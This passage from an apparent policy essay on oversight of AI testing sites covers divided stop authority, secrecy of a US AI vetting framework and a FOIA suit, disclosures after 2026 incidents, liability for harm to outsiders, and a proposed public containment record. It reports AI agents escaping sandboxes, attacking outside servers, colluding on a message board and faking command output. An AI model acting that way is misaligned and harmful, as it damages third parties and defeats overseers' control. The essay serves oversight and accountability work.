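For this to work, the safety officer needs protection from the official. The official shouldn't choose the officer, write their performance review or control their next job. The testing body's director needs similar protection, or the official could get the stop reversed by going to the director's political superiors.

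The official's best objection to dividing authority is that a sudden stop could leave a hospital system half repaired. The parties have to deal with this before the run. If the agent works only on a copy, stopping it can't interrupt patient care. If the ministers insist on a live system, the hospital's own staff should be ready to restore the old version, and the parties should agree on how to stop safely at each stage. If they can't meet both conditions, the inspector should refuse the live demonstration.

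The schemes also differ in what ministers would be told if the run never resumes. Under the single chain, the intelligence agency could advise that the model had performed well for two hours, and the official could present this as a success. Under divided authority, the assessors would report the repairs the agent completed, the unexplained connection and the results of every rehearsal. They might conclude that the model is good at repairing software but nobody yet knows whether it will stay within its limits.

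The ministers could still approve the model under either scheme. They are accountable to voters and may reasonably accept a risk to protect hospitals sooner. With the assessors' report, they would at least know about the connection before they decided.

In an emergency, such as an attack that is already shutting down hospitals, ministers may need an answer the same day. There may be no time to bring in a laboratory and outside assessors, so it would be practical to put most of the roles under a single chain of command. The official in charge should still not be able to overrule a decision to stop, since keeping that power separate takes only one more person.

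## Who checks the supervisors

Dividing authority lets officials check one another, but it doesn't help the owner of a server that an escaped agent might attack. If the site is secret, the owner probably can't see its rules, its results or the names of the people in charge, and has to take someone else's word that the site is sound.

Much of what the owner needs to know has little to do with the secret test. A government can keep its questions and thresholds secret and still publish evidence about containment. A hostile state could use a list of the attacks that testers try, but it would gain very little from learning that an inspector tried and failed to reach the internet from the sandbox last month. For its new framework, the United States has so far published neither the questions and thresholds nor evidence about containment.

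### The reasons for secrecy

Under Executive Order 14409, the benchmark for hacking ability is classified. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that this keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also keeps the benchmark's questions out of training data.

These are good reasons to protect the benchmark, but weaker reasons to protect the framework, which governs how a developer submits a model and who gets early access. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), officials planned to give the details only to participating companies. The review reportedly exempts lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

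CAISI used to provide some public evidence of its own. Hindustan Times reported in June that, as a civilian agency, it could share findings with outside researchers, but that analysts expected this to become less likely as security agencies gained control. White House officials told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with three developers. More recently, they asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Informal reporting makes it harder for outsiders to find out who could overrule a test result.

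### Objections from Congress and advocacy groups

Hickok mainly objects that the order provides no substitute for public scrutiny. It doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Smaller developers and academics can't tell how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently.

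In August, five Democratic senators warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary, and wanted Congress to put the process into law. A test site could also divide its records into an unclassified account and a classified annex.

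In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish its AI framework. In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, also asked for the framework's release. One of its staff told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

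### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the companies taking part and the criteria for giving them access to models, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group argues that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and that a company left out can't find out why. Outside evaluators also can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of failure that occurred at OpenAI in July. Protect Democracy wanted a quick answer because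 each new model goes through the process within weeks.

The complaint partly overstates its case when it describes the framework as part of a secret regulatory regime that decides which models companies may release. The framework is voluntary, and the government used export law to stop Anthropic's models in June. But the complaint also says that Commerce gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to comply, which helps explain why a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

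In a proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to require a search by September 15, the release of records by September 30, and a list explaining anything withheld. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an unsigned blog post based on the government's letter, describes three groups of records:

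- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31
- A seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, totaling 46 pages, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed.

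The messages to companies began on June 25, more than a month before the date on the framework, so the government was choosing who could use a powerful model while it was still writing the rules. It says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists. That is a plausible reason to withhold the names, because attackers could look for companies that aren't on the list, but it doesn't explain why the selection criteria have to be secret.

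The government's argument for withholding the framework is harder to follow. It relies partly on an exemption for properly classified information, but in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified, while saying officials weren't going to "broadcast" such things to everyone. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document later, which classification rules have allowed in some circumstances even after someone requests a record. If only some passages are classified, the law generally requires the government to release the rest, unless another exemption covers it. The government says it can't reasonably separate any part for release.

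The government also relies on an exemption that protects internal advice and presidential communications. Courts generally give more protection to drafts and advice than to rules an agency has adopted. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply, although judges usually defer to the government on national security. Even if Protect Democracy wins, the framework may not cover isolating a model during a test, because the order doesn't require that.

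### What the testers disclosed after the 2026 incidents

No general rule required the organizations involved in the 2026 incidents to give the public a full account. California's disclosure law covers only certain "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The second category might have covered OpenAI's agents, but Google's case probably fell outside both. The state also keeps individual reports confidential.

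The table compares what the four organizations did.

| Organization | What led to the public account | What it published | What outsiders had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Its own security alert | An incident report and a technical report covering 19 actions | That its review of 122 runs missed nothing |
| OpenAI | Its discovery that its agents were behind an attack Hugging Face had already reported | A first statement on July 21 and a 37-page technical report on August 26 | That it had found all the related activity |
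| Anthropic | A search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure | The number of runs searched, the cases found and a later correction | That the search worked, which at first it didn't fully |
| Google | Questions from The Wall Street Journal | Confirmation of three intrusions | Nearly everything, including when and why Gemini stopped |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was unusually frank about its mistakes, such as being slow to reconsider internet access. It also began auditing past tests for similar behavior and said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, though the two organizations were still discussing the review's scope.

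OpenAI's technical report explained much more about how its barriers failed, but later news of the agents' posts on a German wiki showed that it wasn't a complete record of what they had done online. A detailed report can lead readers to think nothing else happened, so it should list any investigations that are still open.

Anthropic's account is the easiest to correct because it includes the number of runs searched as well as the number of intrusions. When Anthropic found another case in August, readers could see how far off the first count had been. If a company reports only the incidents it considers important, outsiders can't calculate a rate or notice a missing case.

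Google did the most urgent thing by telling the three companies and the authorities. It could also have described the failure publicly without naming anyone, as other developers did, even if it feared that a public statement would embarrass the victims or draw attention to their weaknesses. Until September, the public count of incidents was too low, and nobody outside could ask whether Google's own checks had failed.

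Ten House members from both parties wrote in September that Congress can't rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents," according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. One bill they want to advance would create mandatory reporting standards for training data, algorithms and the data models collect in use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. From that description, the bill wouldn't necessarily require a company to report that an agent had got out of a test.

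Congress can also investigate individual incidents. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks. OpenAI pointed to its investigation and published report in reply (Boston 25 News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). In an inquiry, Congress can demand internal messages that a company would never publish, but it usually opens one only after an incident is public.

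### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the July incident. The two groups worked from about 1,300 transcripts and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Protect Democracy's complaint cites their finding that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack.

The review concentrated on the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. Transcripts are good evidence of these, except for the transcripts with faked command output. They are much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's staff let the June 27 run continue, or who decided to restart testing in July. To answer those questions, an investigator needs staff messages, interviews and the authority to keep asking when a manager objects. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder.

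In a separate review, the two nonprofits found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system. Despite the restrictions on their visit, the researchers had much better access than outsiders who rely on a published report. But OpenAI decided whom to invite and what they could see, and another company could refuse the same request.

Air accident investigations offer a better arrangement. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and takes technical help from the manufacturer, but the manufacturer doesn't write the conclusions. Someone investigating an AI system could use the developer's engineers in the same way. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). The letter doesn't specify who would pay the auditors or what they could see, and both would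 affect their independence.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

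The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, but reported being told that the way it was done was the problem. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

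The two accounts partly overlap. An employee assigned to talk to an evaluator could still share something that company policy protects. The public accounts don't settle whether that happened. Deciding would require the messages, the policy and the terms of METR's access.

The dispute could make other employees more cautious, whoever is right, because an engineer who isn't sure what an evaluator may see has good reason to say nothing. California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. An agreement for an outside review should therefore specify which staff may speak to the reviewers, what they may share, and who will settle any doubt within a day or so. It should also bar the company from punishing anyone who follows those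 terms.

### Who is liable when a test harms outsiders

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and enters a company's server in Ohio. The company spends $80,000 finding out what happened and replacing passwords. In principle, it could seek the money from the developer, the contractor that ran the test, or a public agency, but each claim would be difficult for different reasons.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue for their losses, generally if these reach $5,000 within a year. The company would usually have to prove that a person or organization intended the unauthorized access, which would be difficult if the tester believed the sandbox was offline. The case would be stronger if staff saw the agent inside the server and let the run continue. The act doesn't allow lawsuits over negligently designed software, so the company couldn't use it to sue the developer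 merely for building a bad model.

British law has a similar gap, because the basic offense in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only to a person who knows that the access is unauthorized.

Negligence is a more natural claim because it doesn't require intent. The Ohio company would argue that a careful tester would have checked the network first. The voluntary practices that NIST and other agencies published in October could help the company show what careful testers do. The main obstacle is that many American states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and English courts usually do too. The cost of an investigation may count as such a loss even though the intrusion was real.

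### When the government ran the test

The US government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress has agreed to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for negligence by federal employees. The victim first has to file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and can sue if the agency rejects it or doesn't decide within six months.

The act excludes decisions that involve judgment and policy. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a child who caught polio from a vaccine, the Supreme Court held that this exclusion doesn't protect officials who break a specific mandatory rule. For a test site, the difference could decide the case:

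- If an official weighs realism against safety and approves internet access, the government is probably immune, even if the decision was poor.
- If a binding rule requires a connection test before every run and an employee skips it, the exclusion shouldn't apply. The victim still has to prove negligence and a loss that the law covers.

Agencies have an incentive to keep their rules flexible, because they are easier to sue when a rule has no exceptions. Congress could remove this incentive by requiring certain checks.

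A victim abroad is in a worse position because the act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court has interpreted this to cover any injury suffered there, even if the mistake happened in the United States. If the agent had entered a server in Paris, the server's owner probably couldn't bring a claim under the act.

Secrecy makes a lawsuit harder still. The government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and without it the case may fail. The computer fraud act also exempts intelligence agencies' lawfully authorized intelligence activities. An accidental attack on a stranger may not be covered, but the victim would have to learn enough about the test to argue that. CAISI isn't an intelligence agency, so it would have more trouble relying on this exemption.

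In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 generally lets people sue government departments over their employees' negligence much as they could sue a private employer. AISI therefore has no blanket immunity, but a victim would face the limits on claims for financial loss. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the July incident, so there may have been little to claim.

### What contracts can and can't settle

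The Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't make the government pay for an independent contractor's negligence. If a contractor ran the site, the Ohio company would usually have to sue the contractor. The contractor might claim protection because it had followed government instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a contractor can't use the government's immunity if it broke both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. If the contractor left a connection open despite a written order to keep the sandbox offline, that order would weaken its defense.

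The developer, contractor and agency can agree on which of them will ultimately pay for any damage. An outsider can still sue any of them, and the agreement is worth little if the party that promised to pay has no money. A small contractor testing a powerful model should carry insurance that specifically covers damage by an AI agent, since an ordinary policy may exclude it.

Federal agencies generally can't promise to cover unlimited future losses unless Congress has authorized it, because that would commit money they don't have. CAISI therefore can't simply assure a developer that the government will pay for whatever happens during a test.

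A compensation fund paid for by the organizations that run dangerous tests would be fairer to outsiders. Victims would have to show that an agent from a test caused their loss, but not who was careless. The fund could then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This would be especially useful for classified tests, because victims wouldn't need the secret evidence. The site would still have to tell them that a test was responsible.

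### The minimum record a secret site could publish

The record below is a proposal that no agency has adopted, and its figures are invented. A site could publish a record like this every three months, with a three-month delay so that readers can't link an entry to a particular model's release.

| Entry | Example | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The operator, the official in charge and an address for claims | Other staff |
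| Rules | The full text of the containment rules | Questions, thresholds and network maps |
| Volume | Between 1,000 and 2,000 runs | The models and their scores |
| Outside access | Three runs with approved connections | The addresses |
| Barrier checks | 40 checks; one found an open connection, and staff postponed the run | How the connection worked |
| Monitoring | 60 planted violations, all caught | What the violations were |
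| Stops | 11 runs paused; the longest delay after an alert was 22 minutes | What the agents were doing |
| Harm outside | One outside system entered; owner told the same day | The owner's name, unless the owner agrees to publish it |
| Weights | Two copies received, two deleted | Where the site kept them |
| Inspection | The inspector's name, the date and any disagreement with the operator | Classified findings |

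To test whether a record with no reported violations can be trusted, an inspector secretly plants harmless breaches, such as a connection to a forbidden address that the inspector controls, and counts how many the monitors report. The 3/*n* rule for clean runs applies here too. If the monitors catch all 60 planted breaches, and these are independent, they probably miss no more than about 3/60, or 5%, of similar breaches. The result doesn't show how well they would catch a new kind of breach, so the inspector should keep changing the planted ones.

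Outsiders also need some protection against an operator who edits the record later. Before each run, the site could put the plan and stop conditions in a sealed file, add a long random number, and publish only the file's fingerprint. It could do the same with the logs afterwards. A judge or cleared inspector who later opens the files could then detect any change by checking them against the published fingerprints. The random number keeps outsiders from using the fingerprints to test guesses about the contents. Numbering the runs consecutively would make it harder to leave one out.

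An inspector with a security clearance still has to visit, because a log's fingerprint can't show that the original log was accurate. The Government Accountability Office or an agency's inspector general could do this, since neither would work for the people who run the test. Congress would need to guarantee them access to the site and let them publish any disagreement, even if the evidence behind it stays classified.

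The strongest objection is that a foreign intelligence service might combine small facts, such as the number of runs and news of a model's release, to work out when the government tested it. Publishing figures late and as broad ranges reduces that risk, and the inspector could let the site remove a figure if it explains why publishing it is dangerous. The entry for harm outside the site should stay in every record, because the owner of the affected system already has a right to know and the public can't judge the site's safety without it.
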